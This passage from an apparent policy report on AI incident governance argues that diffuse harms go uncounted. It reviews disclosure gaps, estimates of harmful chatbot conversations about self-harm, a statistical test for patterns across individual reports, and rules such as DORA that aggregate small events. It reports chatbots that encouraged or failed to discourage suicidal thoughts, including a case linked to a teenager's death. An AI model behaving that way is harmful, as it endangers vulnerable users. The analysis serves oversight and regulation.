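One of their cases concerns a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. As in Li and colleagues' hypothetical example, no single reply had to cross a safety threshold.

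Better reporting by developers would fill only some of these gaps. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that developers may be unable to detect diffuse harms and then depend on reports from the people affected. They cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. They also say it is unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count one model's harm when it is spread across many people.

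Companies' reports to investors omit much of this harm too. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed before and after each one.

| Kind of incident | Share where the company never disclosed that type of risk |
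|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation | 98% |
| All incidents | 50% |

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. When criminals use a platform for scams, the victims usually bear the loss, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Harm to society rarely gives any one person a legal claim against a company.

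Even a company that disclosed the type of risk may have published only a general warning, without the number of victims. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. The study also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Google's owner, Alphabet.

### More harm or more use

The number of reported incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists report on it more. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from epidemiology to separate the first two causes. It estimates harm and exposure (opportunities for harm) in two periods, then compares how fast each has grown.

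They tried this on conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counted as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
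| Share that were harmful | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" and give it a probability of 59 percent, with a 32 percent chance that the data are too uncertain to classify. Someone who looked at only the rate or only the total would miss one of these changes.

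The totals are probably much too high. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the share of harmful replies from OpenAI's tests on especially difficult conversations, which OpenAI had warned don't represent ordinary use. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. The trend is more reliable, because an error of the same size in both years cancels out. But the trend would be misleading if OpenAI's updates helped more with the test conversations than with ordinary ones.

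The incident databases do not reflect this scale. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general news stories from the matching records in a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. That left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

The method can't yet classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how many people they target and failed attempts mostly go unreported. So researchers can't tell whether rising losses come from more attempts or from more effective ones, which is one of the main things they need to know about AI's effect on fraud.

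### Finding a pattern in individual reports

People who report a bad experience usually want help with their own case. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many systems for such reports never add them up and seem to have had little effect beyond the individual cases. In vaccine safety, by contrast, the US government collects reports of possible side effects in a database called VAERS, and officials look for patterns across them.

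Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test that checks for a pattern after every new report. Suppose men aged 18 to 29 make up 10 percent of vaccinated people. If they account for clearly more than 20 percent of reports about a side effect, the test flags them. In general, the test flags a group when there is good evidence that

share of reports > *β* × share of the population

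where *β* is a number chosen in advance, 2 in this example. A group could also be overrepresented because its members report more readily. If its ratio of reports to actual harm is at most *b* times the average, its true risk is at least *β*/*b* times the average. With *β* at 1.75 and *b* at 1.25, members of the group suffer the harm at least 40 percent more often than the population as a whole.

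Dai and colleagues ran the test on the actual sequence of VAERS reports about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. With *β* set to 2, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, between late February and late March 2021. No single report would have established a pattern. Because the researchers already knew which side effect to examine, the result doesn't show that the test would have found an unknown one as quickly.

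The test detects harm that is unevenly distributed, so it can miss a large total that is spread evenly. If a scam took $3,000 each from people of every age and region at the same rate, no group would stand out, however much they lost in total. A regulator could also use the test to compare AI models instead of groups of people. A model with 10 percent of all use but 25 percent of fraud complaints would deserve investigation. But victims rarely know which model a scammer used, so their complaints lack the information needed for this comparison.

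### Rules that combine small events

Several existing rules add together events that would be too small to matter separately. The rules differ in which events they combine and in who has the data.

| Rule | Events that count together | Period | Trigger | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Computer failures or attacks at one financial firm with the same apparent root cause | At least two within six months | Together they meet the criteria for a major incident | The firm |
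| SEC rule on cyber incidents, adopted in 2023 | Related break-ins to one company's systems | None fixed | Together they would matter to a reasonable investor | The company |
| Vaccine monitoring with the test by Dai and colleagues | Reports of one side effect after vaccination | From the first report onwards | One group's share of reports is far above its share of vaccinated people | Public agencies |
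| Bank of England impact tolerances | The effects of a disruption to one important service | As long as the disruption lasts | The disruption goes beyond a limit that the firm set in advance | The firm |
| US environmental review under the rules withdrawn in 2025 | A project's effects and those of other past, present and foreseeable projects | None fixed | The combined effect is significant | The agency reviewing the project |

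DORA has the most precise grouping rule, which can count repeated failures together if they have the same cause. Suppose a faulty update brings down a bank's payment service four times in five months, affecting 30,000 different customers each time. The thresholds for a major incident include 100,000 affected customers, a loss of more than €100,000 and a disruption of more than 24 hours. No single failure reaches the customer threshold, but the four together affect 120,000 customers and pass it. Even DORA would not add together four failures with unrelated causes.

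The SEC's rule is looser about cause. When it adopted the rule, the SEC gave two examples of related break-ins: the same attacker making many small attacks on a company, and several attackers exploiting the same weakness. The company must normally report within four business days of deciding that the combined effect is material.

The Bank of England's tolerances are closest in name to tolerance-based monitoring, but they are less useful for adding up harm. A firm decides in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable, such as a payment system being down for a day. Ten separate one-hour failures could each stay within that limit.

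American environmental review used to go furthest in adding small effects together. Federal regulations from 1978 required agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other projects, including other people's projects. One factory's wastewater might be harmless by itself but significant in a river that already received waste from nine others. The White House office responsible for these regulations withdrew them in April 2025. The following month, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court held that an agency doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects that might follow from the one it is reviewing.

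### What would work for AI

Grouping by cause would work well when one company controls the cause. In the Grok case, xAI could have counted the images its tool produced without identifying any victims. A rule like DORA's could have required the company to report them as a single incident once the number passed a limit.

The SEC's second example fits misuse by unrelated criminals. If a hundred gangs exploit the same weakness in a model's safeguards, a regulator could treat their crimes as one incident, and the developer could prevent further crimes by fixing it. But much fraud exploits no such weakness, because the requests look innocent and the model works as its developer intended.

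Grouping incidents would achieve little without a lower threshold. California's $1 billion threshold is roughly 10,000 times DORA's threshold for financial loss. The extortionist who used Claude Code demanded far less than $1 billion in total, but payments from just two victims would probably have exceeded DORA's threshold.

The harder difference is who has the data. A bank knows how much money it lost and which customers a failure affected, but an AI developer seldom learns what happened to the victims. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and use it to argue for mandatory reporting. Developers can see the danger but have little incentive to report it, and the people who could measure the harm can't tell where it came from.

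Many models also contribute to the same total. DORA, the SEC's rule and the Bank of England's tolerances all apply to one firm at a time. Under similar limits for AI, national fraud losses could double even if every developer stayed within its own limit. To detect this, a public agency would have to group fraud cases by type of crime instead of by model, much as VAERS combines reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers. The agency could use banks' loss figures and developers' counts of banned accounts to set a normal range for the total, and ask developers for more detail when losses fell outside that range.

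*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom requested, recommended a system for reporting harm from AI after release and noted that existing regulators might be able to act on what it revealed. The report also advised policymakers to be ready to change a threshold's unit of measurement, as well as its value, if the threshold stops serving its purpose. For fraud, that could mean measuring losses per year instead of losses per incident.

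Damage to trust in information would need yearly surveys instead, because hardly anyone files a complaint about trusting the news less.
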